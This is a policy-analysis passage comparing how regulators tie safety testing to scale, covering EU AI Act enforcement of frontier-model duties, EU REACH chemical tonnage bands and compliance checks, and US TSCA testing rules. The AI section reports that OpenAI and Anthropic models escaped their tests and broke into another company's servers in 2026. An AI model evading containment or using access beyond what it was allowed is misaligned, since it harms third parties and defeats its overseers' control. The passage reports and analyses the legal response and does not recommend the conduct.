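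The states are also less able to check the tests. Neither California's nor New York's law lets the state evaluate a model itself, as Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission do. An Attorney General would mostly have to compare what a company promised in its framework with what it published, and look for incident reports that were late or missing. Illinois's Attorney General will have more evidence from 2028, when annual compliance audits begin.

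### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, probably on 24 August, the date given by Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already been sent requests. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), she wrote about the requests on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, and the Commission confirmed them to reporters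 on 1 September.

In an October interview reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data. These numbers fit the Commission's total of more than 30. Mondaq reports more than 30 for the copyright questions alone, probably because it confused the total with the copyright figure.

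The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The safety questions covered several of the duties in Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists the subjects:

- how the company protects its models and data centres, including against theft by people or by other AI systems
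- how much access it gives outside evaluators
- what it does about their safety recommendations
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how to conduct an external evaluation. The guidance could matter more than the questions, because Article 55 gives the Commission few standards for judging a developer's tests.

According to Mätzler, each request was titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but Article 91 requires model developers to supply what the Commission asks for. Mondaq and dpa both describe these requests as binding.

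### Do the rules cover a model that escapes from a test?

The requests followed break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that became public in July 2026. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before then, and left open whether they would "follow up more formally". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, states that the AI Office followed up more formally because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

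*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The models did the damage during tests, and Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers the evaluation of an unreleased model. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could reply that breaking into another company's servers falls under this exception. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

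The Commission has a stronger case where the model was already on sale. Only one of the three Anthropic models was internal, and Stan reports that the OpenAI models involved included Sol, the company's flagship at the time. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. If the companies' reading prevailed, the Act would require developers to evaluate their most capable models but would not cover accidents during pre-release evaluations.

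As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that the Commission had itself evaluated a model under Article 92, requested measures under Article 93 or imposed a fine under Article 101.

### How many people do the work

Published staffing figures for the AI Office range from about 35 to 145 because they count different groups. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, citing a Commission official who counted 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament in a reply that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan's figure of 36 covers only the evaluation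 unit.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. According to Soares, these posts are only proposed and depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The office has 38 people on its safety team and about ten companies answering questions on safety, or fewer than four staff per company. This may be enough to read the replies, but a full evaluation of even one model would take up much of the team, especially if it had to build its own tests for biological or cyber risks. The Commission will therefore probably depend on outside experts. The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise it on testing models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

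### Dialogue or early penalties

Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She estimated that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She also warned against waiting for a visible accident before looking at biological risks or loss of control.

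*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which these are not sufficient. There is a practical case for starting with discussions, since developers know far more about testing their models than the regulator does. A small office also learns more from engineers who explain their tests willingly than from lawyers who answer as narrowly as possible.

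Dialogue works only while developers have a reason to cooperate, and the first requests suggest that the Commission understands this. Mondaq reports that the copyright questions went to companies that had stayed out of the informal discussions. OpenAI and Anthropic received formal questions even though they had been talking to the Commission. The Commission sent the requests three weeks after its powers began, which met part of what Touzet asked for. Its response to an unsatisfactory answer will determine whether developers take the later steps seriously.

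The US government makes those later steps politically riskier. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most developers above the European threshold are American, so a large fine under Article 101 would probably fall on an American company and provoke the same response. The Google fine shows that such threats have not stopped the Commission from penalising American companies, but they could make it slower to act where the law is uncertain, as it is for models that escape from their tests.

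## How does the EU tie chemical testing to tonnage, and was the testing done?

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, too short a time to show whether developers above the compute threshold test their models properly. REACH, the EU regulation that ties chemical safety data to tonnage, has a much longer record, having been in force since 2007. Companies have filed tens of thousands of registrations, but many of those that officials examined closely lacked data the law required.

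### No data, no market

The European Union's REACH regulation, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), requires a company to register a substance before it makes or imports one tonne or more of it a year in the EU. The company must send the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on the substance's properties, hazards and uses. Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". REACH moved the work of gathering and evaluating this information to companies. Stoykova (2025), in *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology*, explains that the authorities had to do this work under the earlier rules, and that they had little information on substances already in use.

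The regulation has four tonnage bands, each with an annex that lists the standard data. A company in a higher band must also provide the data for all the lower bands.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Annex | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Physical and chemical properties; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; mutations in bacteria; short-term poisoning; growth of algae |
| 10 to 100 | VIII | 28-day toxicity study; screening for effects on reproduction and development; further mutation and environmental tests; a chemical safety report |
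| 100 to 1,000 | IX | 90-day toxicity study; study of effects on unborn young; long-term tests on aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | X | An extended reproduction study as a standard requirement; further long-term health and environmental studies |

The tests take longer and use more animals in each higher tonnage band. Labcorp, a testing company, says in its guide *Understanding Annexes VII-X* that the only Annex VII test requiring live vertebrates is the one for short-term poisoning. A 90-day study requires dosing animals every day, and the extended reproduction study also follows their offspring. Between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, a company must do the extended study only if earlier results give cause for concern, such as damage to reproductive organs, according to reachonline.eu's *Toxicological Information*.

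### One substance as its volume grows

A company that invents a solvent and sells 0.8 tonnes of it in the first year does not have to register it. Before sales pass one tonne, the company must register the solvent and supply the Annex VII data, which are enough while it sells less than 10 tonnes a year.

When the company reaches 10 tonnes, it must immediately tell ECHA which additional data it needs, according to reachonline.eu's *Registration of Substances*. ECHA can then point it to studies that other companies have already done. The company must now provide the results of the Annex VIII tests and a chemical safety assessment, which determines the level of exposure that people should not exceed. If the solvent is hazardous, the assessment must also estimate how much workers, consumers and the environment will be exposed to it.

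At 100 tonnes, the company needs ECHA's approval before it starts the next animal tests. Its dossier must contain "a proposal and a time schedule" for the Annex IX data, according to reachonline.eu's *Annex IX*. ECHA publishes any proposal for an animal test and invites others to send in existing results. It then drafts a decision, gives the company 30 days to comment, and approves, changes or rejects the test. The procedure is meant to keep companies from repeating animal tests. The company can keep selling the solvent in the meantime, so a valid dossier may contain a plan for a long-term study but no results from it. The same procedure applies to the Annex X studies at 1,000 tonnes.

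People may use the solvent for years at 90 tonnes a year before anyone tests how three months of daily exposure affects animals. REACH allows this because fewer people are exposed at lower volumes and because the tests would cost a large part of what a low-volume product earns.

### What the bands leave out

Many substances in the lowest band need much less data than Annex VII lists, because lawmakers weakened this band before they adopted REACH. If a substance was already on the EU market under the old rules, a company that makes or imports 1 to 10 tonnes a year may be able to supply only physical and chemical data. It must supply the full set if evidence or computer predictions suggest that the substance may cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm, or that it persists in the environment and builds up in living things. It must also do so if the substance has widespread uses, for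 example in consumer products, and is probably hazardous in some other way.

Labcorp says a company can qualify for the reduced requirement if it can make the case that a substance is low risk. That case is easiest to make for a little-studied substance, because there is little evidence of harm to explain away. The EU planned to revise REACH to require more data at low volumes, but cancelled the revision in April 2026, according to Z2Data's *Why REACH Annex XVII Is Creating New Material Compliance Risks*.

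Article 2 of the EU regulation exempts polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, from registration and evaluation at any volume, even millions of tonnes. Companies generally still have to register the smaller molecules from which they build a polymer. Uses in medicines and food are also exempt because other EU laws cover them.

The bands apply to each company's volume, not the market total. If 20 companies each sell 8 tonnes of a substance a year, Europe uses 160 tonnes, but none of the companies has to do a 28-day study. One company selling all 160 tonnes would have to do that study and propose a 90-day one. Tonnage per company is therefore a poor measure of exposure for substances with many small suppliers.

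Companies that register the same substance normally file their test data together. The lead registrant submits the shared part of the dossier, and each of the others adds its own details and tonnage. The companies whose tonnage band requires a study split its cost, and REACH has a procedure for settling disputes when an earlier registrant refuses to share its results. A company can opt out of the shared data, for instance because it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of studies. ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* reports that ECHA examined 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out in this way and found almost all of them non-compliant in 2025.

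### Three deadlines and nearly 90,000 registrations

Companies had to register new substances from the start, but had up to ten years to register those already on the market. The first deadline, 1 December 2010, applied to substances above 1,000 tonnes a year and to the most hazardous ones at lower volumes, according to ChemistryViews. Companies had to register substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes by the end of May 2013, and the rest, down to one tonne, by 31 May 2018. The early deadline for the most hazardous substances shows that lawmakers considered existing evidence of danger as well as volume.

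By the last deadline, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations (Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*). These cover far fewer substances, because several companies usually register the same one. ECHA's later checks covered about five registrations per substance, and at that ratio the total would be very roughly 20,000 substances.

### A complete dossier and a compliant one

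Every new registration goes through a largely automated completeness check. Software checks that the dossier has an entry wherever the company's tonnage band requires one, and ECHA confirms that the company has paid the fee. Under Article 20 of REACH, this check does not assess the quality or adequacy of the data. If the dossier passes, the company gets a registration number and can sell the substance.

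A dossier can be complete without a required study if it gives a reason for leaving the study out. ECHA's *Repeated Dose Toxicity and Reproductive Toxicity Data* gives the example of a substance that disintegrates immediately, for which the dossier may omit the 28-day study if there are enough data on the breakdown products. Only a specialist can judge whether the reason is true, because a program can only detect that the company has given one.

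ECHA's staff make that judgement in the compliance check, where they assess whether the data in the dossier meet the legal requirements. ECHA's *What is Compliance Check?* distinguishes overall checks, which cover everything needed for safe use, from targeted ones, which may cover only one or two properties. If ECHA finds a gap, it has 12 months from the start of the check to draft a decision requesting the missing information. The company then has 30 days to comment before the decision becomes final. REACH sets no time limit after registration, so ECHA can return to a dossier many years later.

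The gaps extend beyond the expensive studies. In one decision, ECHA asked for three tests from Annex VII, the lowest level: skin allergy, mutations in bacteria and aquatic plant growth.

REACH originally required ECHA to check only 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, which, even with national penalties, was not enough to make industry comply. Officials had expected it to be when the EU adopted the law, according to the action plan that ECHA later drew up with the Commission. Random checks at this rate give companies little financial reason to comply if there is no penalty. Suppose a required study costs €400,000. A company that leaves it out has a 95% chance of not being checked, and if it is checked, it only has to buy the study it should already have bought. The expected cost of leaving the study out is therefore €20,000.

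In June 2019 the European Commission (2019) announced that it would raise the minimum to 20%, and the member states' representatives agreed unanimously that September (European Commission). The deadline for reaching 20% was the end of 2023 for volumes of 100 tonnes or more and is the end of 2027 for smaller volumes. The plan also committed ECHA to screening every dossier and to starting compliance checks on at least 30% of substances.

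ECHA had checked 23% of all registrations by the end of 2024, and 34% of those at 100 tonnes or more, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). These percentages overstate the amount of checking, because one check of a shared dossier can cover several companies. In 2025, for example, 214 checks covered nearly 1,200 registrations but only 196 substances.

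### How many dossiers lacked data

ECHA's checks have consistently found problems in most of the dossiers it selected. By the end of 2013, it had checked more than 1,000 dossiers from the first deadline for substances above 1,000 tonnes, and 69% were non-compliant (ChemistryViews). Schober reports in *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data* that about 75% of the dossiers checked lacked important information, citing ECHA's 2018 evaluation report. In 2020, 240 of 271 checks (88%) led to a draft decision requesting more data, according to CIRS Group's *2020 Compliance Check Results*. These decisions contained 1,365 requests, an average of between five and six each.

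ECHA chose some of its early dossiers at random, but it now selects mainly substances that may be hazardous or widely used, and dossiers that seem to have gaps. This targeting raises the failure rate, so the rise from 69% to 88% does not mean that dossiers got worse, and 88% is not an estimate for dossiers in general.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) came closer to such an estimate by checking whole tonnage bands, more than 3,800 dossiers (BfR 2018). It began with 1,814 dossiers from the 2010 deadline for substances above 1,000 tonnes. The German Environment Agency, which commissioned the work, reported that 58% of these failed at least one of the seven requirements examined and 27% failed two or more.

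A second stage looked at the companies' reasons for omitting tests. Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* and EVISA (2018) both report that 32% of chemicals were non-compliant and 31% compliant, with the rest uncertain. These figures are probably averages over the individual data requirements, not shares of chemicals. If 58% of the dossiers had already failed at least one requirement, the share of failing chemicals is very unlikely to have dropped to 32% after a closer look.

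The unit of analysis is clearer in the third stage. In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) screened 2,053 dossiers for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. They classified each dossier's entries for eight properties, such as whether the substance damages genes or accumulates in animals, as compliant, non-compliant or too complex to decide. They then drew 500 dossiers at random and examined the companies' stated reasons for not doing standard tests.

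| Entries examined | Compliant | Non-compliant | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight properties, after screening (2,053 dossiers) | 24% | 8% | 67% |
| All eight properties, after every check (500 dossiers) | 45% | 24% | 31% |
| Genetic damage, after every check | 57% | about 32% | 11% |
| Reproductive toxicity, after every check | 14% | 9% | 76% |

The 24% is a share of entries, of which each dossier has eight, and not a share of registrations, as Schober presents it. The worst results were for toxicity to wildlife, where 46% of entries were non-compliant, so at least 46% of dossiers had a fault. The true share is probably higher, since some of the other dossiers will have failed on another property. If each of the eight properties had an independent 24% failure rate, about 89% of dossiers (1 − 0.76^8) would have at least one fault. Faults probably cluster in badly prepared dossiers,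 which would put the true share between 46% and 89%. On that reading, ECHA's failure rates are fairly close to the German ones.

Oertel and colleagues checked whether a company's justification met the formal conditions, not whether the science behind it was sound. They warn that their verdicts are not equivalent to ECHA's legal findings. A fuller review would have resolved many of the undecided entries and might have rejected some they passed.

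### Data without tests

The German results also show that companies seldom met a requirement by doing the standard test. Oertel and colleagues found an accepted guideline study on the registered substance itself for only 12% of the entries they screened. Another 4% contained a test proposal, which counted as compliant. A further 8% needed no test, for example because the EU already classified the substance as hazardous.

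In 57% of entries, the company used a substitute for the standard test or gave a reason for omitting it. The most common substitute was read-across, in which a company uses results from a chemically similar substance. Of the read-across cases, 61% met the formal conditions and 17% did not, usually because the company had not justified the comparison or the original study was inadequate. Only 28% of cases that combined several weaker pieces of evidence met the conditions, and the researchers could not judge almost half.

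Companies that rely on substitutes for new tests are not necessarily evading REACH, which allows new tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. Two similar solvents, for example, may not need separate animal studies. Companies have also done a lot of testing. The Commission first estimated that compliance would require 2.6 million animals, and Stoykova reports that the number used has already reached twice that.

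Some of the non-compliance stems from a dispute about methods. Stoykova criticises ECHA for generally accepting non-animal data only when the method directly replaces a standard animal test and has been fully validated, which can take 20 years. She also cites an EU Court of Justice ruling that companies must use other methods where they can, even after ECHA has asked for an animal test, and that ECHA must then examine what they submit. A rejected dossier may therefore contain evidence that some toxicologists would accept. This argument does not apply to companies that supplied neither a suitable study nor an adequate reason, as happened in 8% of the entries in the German screening.

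### What companies do near a tonnage line

A company just above a tonnage threshold can save money by selling slightly less. Suppose it sells 105 tonnes a year at a profit of €1,000 a tonne, and the additional studies required at 100 tonnes cost €600,000. Cutting sales to 99 tonnes would reduce its profit by €6,000 a year, so the studies would cost as much as 100 years of lost profit. The company might also divide the substance between two subsidiaries, because REACH counts volume separately for each legal entity that makes or imports it.

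REACH requires a company to update its registration when its volume moves into a higher or lower tonnage band. ECHA states in its decisions that the information a company must provide depends on its band, so a company that moves down has to provide less. Outsiders can hardly tell whether it moved down to avoid a test, since a smaller declared volume may reflect weaker sales.

Companies can also cross a tonnage threshold without reporting it. ECHA's 2021 report on how REACH was working cited a finding that 55% of companies had no system for keeping their dossiers up to date and that 18% had broken the duty to update them (Food Packaging Forum). These figures cover every kind of update, not just changes in tonnage.

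A company that receives a draft request for data may also stop making or importing the substance. Under Article 50 of REACH, its registration then ceases to be valid, and ECHA normally cannot ask it for more information. The company needs a new registration to return to the market. If it had already stopped before ECHA drafted the request, its registration stays in place with a volume of zero until production restarts. In both cases, the authorities can still demand information if there is evidence of a long-term risk and the company's product contributed significantly to it.

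This treatment is reasonable for future exposure, because a substance that nobody sells will not reach new users. But people who have already used it will not find out what the study would have shown. If other companies still sell the substance, they have to supply the data and share the cost among fewer members, which may lead some of them to leave as well.

### One agency finds the faults, and 27 states punish them

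ECHA can demand a study but cannot fine a company that fails to deliver it. Article 126 of REACH leaves penalties to the member states, which must make them effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The AI Act, by contrast, lets the Commission both investigate and fine the developers of general-purpose models.

CIRS Group's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* (2018), which relays ECHA's position, reports that a large majority of companies bring their dossiers into line after a formal request. If a company does not, the case passes to the national authority. That authority has to decide how much effort to spend on a fault that another body found, in a dossier for a substance that may be sold mostly in other countries.

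Meanwhile the company can usually keep selling. A registration remains valid after the completeness check unless an authority takes further action, so "no data, no market" in practice requires a complete dossier, whatever the quality of its data. When the German results appeared in 2018, officials planned discussions, a workshop and non-binding guidance, and EVISA reported that they foresaw no extra enforcement in the short term. The German Environment Agency's *REACH Weiterentwicklung* (2020), a study of both kinds of check, concluded that the law itself needed clarification.

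National inspectors are better placed than ECHA to find substances with no registration, which ECHA cannot discover by reading dossiers. In a project focused on imports, one in three of the substances they checked in mixtures lacked a registration, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026). The inspectors were looking for offenders, so the rate for all imports is probably lower.

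ECHA's five-year report of June 2026 still lists poor data quality and late updates among the main obstacles to making REACH work (Certifico, 2026). ECHA also finds that member states need to provide more leadership and resources, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*.

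## What came of volume-based chemical testing in the United States?

American law also lets the government require testing based on a chemical's production volume, but the requirement is not automatic, as it is under REACH. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to justify each testing requirement and issue it as a regulation. In almost three decades, it required testing this way for fewer than 200 chemicals.

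### Risk, quantity and missing data

Congress declared in TSCA that the companies that make and process chemicals should be responsible for producing data on their effects. Under Section 4, however, a company had to run tests only if EPA issued a rule requiring them, and EPA first had to make three findings:

1. Either the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, or companies produce it in "substantial quantities". In the second case, substantial quantities must also enter the environment, or people must have significant or substantial exposure to it.
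2. The existing data are not enough to predict the chemical's effects.
3. Testing is necessary to fill the gap.

The risk finding is circular when nobody has studied a chemical. To require toxicity tests on this basis, EPA needed evidence that the chemical might be harmful, but those tests would be the main source of such evidence. Heim and Koessler see the same problem in using dangerous-capability tests to decide which AI models need testing. The word "may" helped a little, since EPA did not have to prove harm. According to EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Rules*, a 1988 court ruling also let the agency infer that people were exposed if the evidence made this more than a theoretical possibility. But EPA still needed some reason to suspect that the chemical was harmful.

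The quantity finding was meant to avoid this problem. EPA could require tests without evidence of harm if companies made a lot of the solvent, many people were exposed to it, and nobody knew its effects.

### The cumene case

EPA relied on the quantity finding for cumene, a liquid that companies use to make the industrial chemicals phenol and acetone. American companies produced about 3.3 billion pounds of it in 1984, mostly around Houston and Philadelphia. In 1985 EPA proposed a test rule based on both risk and quantity. The Chemical Manufacturers Association then submitted test results that weakened the evidence that cumene might cause mutations and cancer. EPA still lacked data on the effects of long-term exposure, so it dropped the risk finding from its final rule in 1988 and relied on quantity alone. Without the quantity finding, it would probably have had to abandon the rule.

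The association sued, arguing that a quantity was "substantial" only if it could realistically cause harm, assuming the chemical was highly toxic. A federal appeals court rejected this in April 1990. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Garwood (1990) noted that Congress had written "risk" into only one of the two alternatives. The finding that data were missing already tied the testing to health concerns, so EPA did not also have to show a hypothetical danger. The court also refused to require proof that cumene stays in the environment, where half of it breaks down in a day or two.

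EPA lost on a different point. It had never explained how much was "substantial". In 1981 it had called strict numerical definitions "neither feasible nor desirable at this stage" and said it would decide case by case, and it had published no standard since. The court sent the case back for EPA to state its criteria but left the test rule in force, partly because the companies had probably finished the first tests by then.

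EPA published numerical criteria in May 1993, 17 years after Congress passed the Act. A chemical must meet the production criterion and at least one of the criteria for release or exposure. The table applies these criteria to the figures from the cumene case.

| Criterion | Level | Cumene |
|---|---|---|
| Production or import | 1 million pounds a year (about 454 tonnes) | Met: 3.3 billion pounds |
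| Release to the environment | 1 million pounds, or 10% of production | Met on EPA's estimate (3 million pounds), but not on the industry's (844,000) |
| Workers exposed | 1,000 | Not met: 700 to 800 |
| Consumers exposed | 10,000 | No figure |
| General population exposed | 100,000 | Met, if living near a plant counts: 13.5 million people |

Cumene would have qualified even using the industry's emissions estimate, because so many people lived near the plants. EPA also kept a looser criterion, "significant" exposure, which it judges case by case.

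### How few chemicals EPA tested by rule

Passing the 1-million-pound threshold did not require a company to test anything. To require testing, EPA still had to gather evidence of release or exposure, show that data were missing, publish a proposal, answer comments and be ready to defend the rule in court. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that this took 2 to 10 years. An earlier GAO report had put the cost to EPA at about $68,500 to $234,000 per rule.

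EPA officials told GAO that exposure was particularly hard to determine. They needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with a chemical, whether people breathed it in or absorbed it through the skin, how much they took in and for how long. Measuring this for thousands of chemicals was impractical, so EPA had to rely mostly on estimates. The quantity finding therefore replaced evidence of harm with evidence of exposure, which was easier to get but still took years to assemble.

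By 2005 EPA had required tests by rule for 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals on its inventory, or about 0.2%. Companies made many of these chemicals in small amounts, so a fairer comparison is with the 2,863 that they made or imported in quantities above 1 million pounds in 1990. Even if all 185 had been among them, EPA would have required tests for only 6%. It had averaged about seven chemicals a year since it began reviewing them in 1979, and at that rate it would have needed about 400 years to cover all 2,863.

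EPA also obtained data by negotiation. It began making voluntary testing agreements with companies in 1979, but a federal court ruled in 1984 that it could not use them to avoid rulemaking. In 1986 EPA introduced agreements that it regarded as enforceable. Testing under these agreements usually began within a year, because EPA did not have to make the findings about risk or exposure. By 2005 the agreements covered about 60 chemicals. For another 250, EPA formally decided not to require tests, in some cases because companies had supplied the data while it was preparing a rule. The threat of a rule produced some testing that is not counted in the figure of 185. However, agreements worked only with willing companies, and generally bound only those that signed.

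### The High Production Volume Challenge

In 1998 EPA checked what data were publicly available on the 2,863 high-volume chemicals. It looked for six kinds of data that governments had agreed were necessary for a first assessment: short-term toxicity, long-term toxicity, effects on reproduction and development, mutations, harm to wildlife, and what happens to the chemical in the environment. Only 7% of the chemicals had all six, 50% had some but not all, and 43% had none. A year earlier, the Environmental Defense Fund had reported that 29% of high-volume chemicals met minimum requirements for health data.

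EPA estimated that a full set of basic tests cost about $200,000 per chemical. Testing the roughly 1,230 chemicals with no data would therefore have cost about $246 million, which a large industry could afford. Requiring the tests by rule would have been slow, so EPA asked companies to volunteer. In October 1998 its head, Carol Browner, wrote to the chief executives of more than 900 companies, inviting them to join the High Production Volume Challenge. The Environmental Defense Fund supported the programme, as did the trade association that had fought the cumene rule and later became the American Chemistry Council.

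A company joined the programme by sponsoring a chemical, alone or with others. It then had to provide the basic data by collecting existing studies, predicting the chemical's properties with models, or running new tests. Animal welfare groups objected that the programme would lead to a lot of new animal testing. In October 1999 EPA responded by asking sponsors to make the most of existing data and to group similar chemicals so that data on some could be used to estimate the properties of others (read-across). It also dropped some tests for chemicals that never leave closed factory systems, and gave outsiders time to comment on test plans. These changes reduced animal testing, but they also meant that sponsored chemicals did not always undergo new tests.

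Companies sponsored most of the chemicals. In 2005 GAO reported that more than 300 still had no sponsor. A review by the Environmental Defense Fund in 2004 had looked at 532 chemicals that had been without one:

- 266 were probably no longer above 1 million pounds a year
- 156 probably still needed a sponsor
- 103 had an unclear status
- 7 seemed to be getting a sponsor

Half of these chemicals had dropped out because production had changed, which shows how quickly a list based on one year's volumes goes out of date. Meanwhile, production of other chemicals not on the original list had grown past 1 million pounds. Industry groups promised data on some of these, but GAO doubted that the data would be sufficient or timely. EPA also had no programme for testing low-volume chemicals that might later become high-volume ones.

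For chemicals that nobody sponsored, EPA went back to issuing rules that required testing. These rules covered 17 chemicals in 2006 and another 34 by 2013. EPA had also proposed a rule for 23 more but had not finished it. The 51 chemicals in the finished rules were about a sixth of those GAO had counted as unsponsored. A company that refused to volunteer therefore had a good chance of never having to test, or at least of postponing the cost for many years.

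### New chemicals and the low-volume exemption

TSCA does not set a standard list of tests for new chemicals either. A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts production and submit any test data it has, but it does not have to generate any. GAO reported that only about 15% of these notices contained health or safety data. EPA filled the gaps by comparing each new chemical with tested chemicals of similar structure. These comparisons were useful for identifying suspicious chemicals but less reliable for predicting general health effects.

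The notice includes an estimate of how much of the chemical the company will produce. If production later far exceeds that estimate, the company usually does not have to tell EPA, unless EPA has issued an order or a separate rule for that chemical. EPA could therefore approve a chemical because it expected little exposure, and then not learn that sales had grown.

EPA partly dealt with this by adding its own volume thresholds. EPA's *Exposure-Based Policy under Section 5 of TSCA* sets a threshold of 100,000 kilograms a year, together with exposure or release criteria, for requesting tests. EPA and the company usually agree on the tests in a consent order. Some orders let production begin and require toxicity tests only when it reaches a set volume. Such an order works much like a REACH tonnage band, except that EPA has to negotiate it chemical by chemical.

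A company that makes a new chemical in small volumes can apply for a low-volume exemption from the full notice, and EPA has 30 days to review the application instead of 90. EPA introduced the exemption in August 1985 for chemicals made in amounts up to 1,000 kilograms a year, and raised the limit to 10,000 kilograms in 1995. A company planning to make 8 tonnes of a new chemical a year can apply in the United States without running any new tests, while in the EU it would have to register the chemical and supply the Annex VII data.

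EPA can refuse the exemption even to a chemical with a low enough volume if the chemical may pose an unreasonable risk. In December 2024 EPA also made new PFAS ineligible. PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals, many of which break down so slowly that even small amounts build up in the environment.

Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that EPA has been exceeding both the 30-day period for the shorter review and the 90-day period. On 1 June 2026, EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions on new chemicals and new uses. The law firm expected Congress to address the backlog in new legislation (*What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*).

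### Testing by order since 2016

In 2016 Congress amended TSCA to make testing easier to require. EPA must now designate chemicals as high or low priority and evaluate the risks of the high-priority ones, normally within three years. It can require tests whenever it needs new information for such an evaluation, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous or that exposure is substantial. It can also order companies to do this testing without going through the long rulemaking process. EPA can still require tests by making one of the older findings about danger or exposure.

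Congress attached conditions to the new power. EPA must publish a statement of need explaining why it lacks the information, how it used the data already available and why an order is better than a rule. If it wants tests on vertebrate animals, it must justify them and consider alternatives such as computer models. It must also consider the tests' cost and whether laboratories can do them.

The first court ruling on this power came in July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA’s Chemical Test Authority* (2024). It concerned 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in chemical production, which EPA had made a high priority in December 2019. In March 2022 EPA ordered seven companies to test the chemical's long-term effects on earthworms and birds. The bird test, which EPA estimated would cost $288,283, involved feeding the chemical to quail and observing their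 reproduction. The Vinyl Institute, a trade group acting for the companies, challenged only the bird test.

The court struck down the order because EPA had not publicly explained its reasons. In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Henderson (2024) found that EPA had considered several alternatives to animal testing and had good reasons for rejecting them. For example, one program predicted hazards only for aquatic species, and another predicted only cancer in humans. But EPA had kept this analysis in files that the companies saw only after they sued, so the court would not consider it. The order itself said only that no suitable alternative existed. It also did not explain why EPA could not use existing results from mammals to predict effects on birds, and the public record did not include the cost estimate.

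The court rejected the arguments that would have limited EPA's power most. The Vinyl Institute wanted EPA to show, before ordering a test, that birds were exposed to potentially toxic amounts of the chemical. Henderson wrote that this would reverse the burden that TSCA places on manufacturers. The court also ruled that EPA could choose an order over a rule because an order was faster, and that it did not have to run simpler screening tests first if it had properly assessed the existing data. One of the three judges did not join the parts of the opinion on exposure and on the choice of an order.

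The ruling therefore left the 2016 solution to the circularity problem in place. EPA can still order a test without evidence of harm, but it has to document its reasons thoroughly at the outset. That is hard to do for many chemicals at once. EPA calls preparing an order "complex and resource-intensive". The agency must find every company that makes the chemical, assess the economic burden and, according to an EPA press release, settle claims that the link between a company and a chemical is a trade secret. Industry groups have since cited the ruling in comments on EPA's paperwork for PFAS orders, and argue that the agency underestimates the work the orders create (Bergeson & Campbell).

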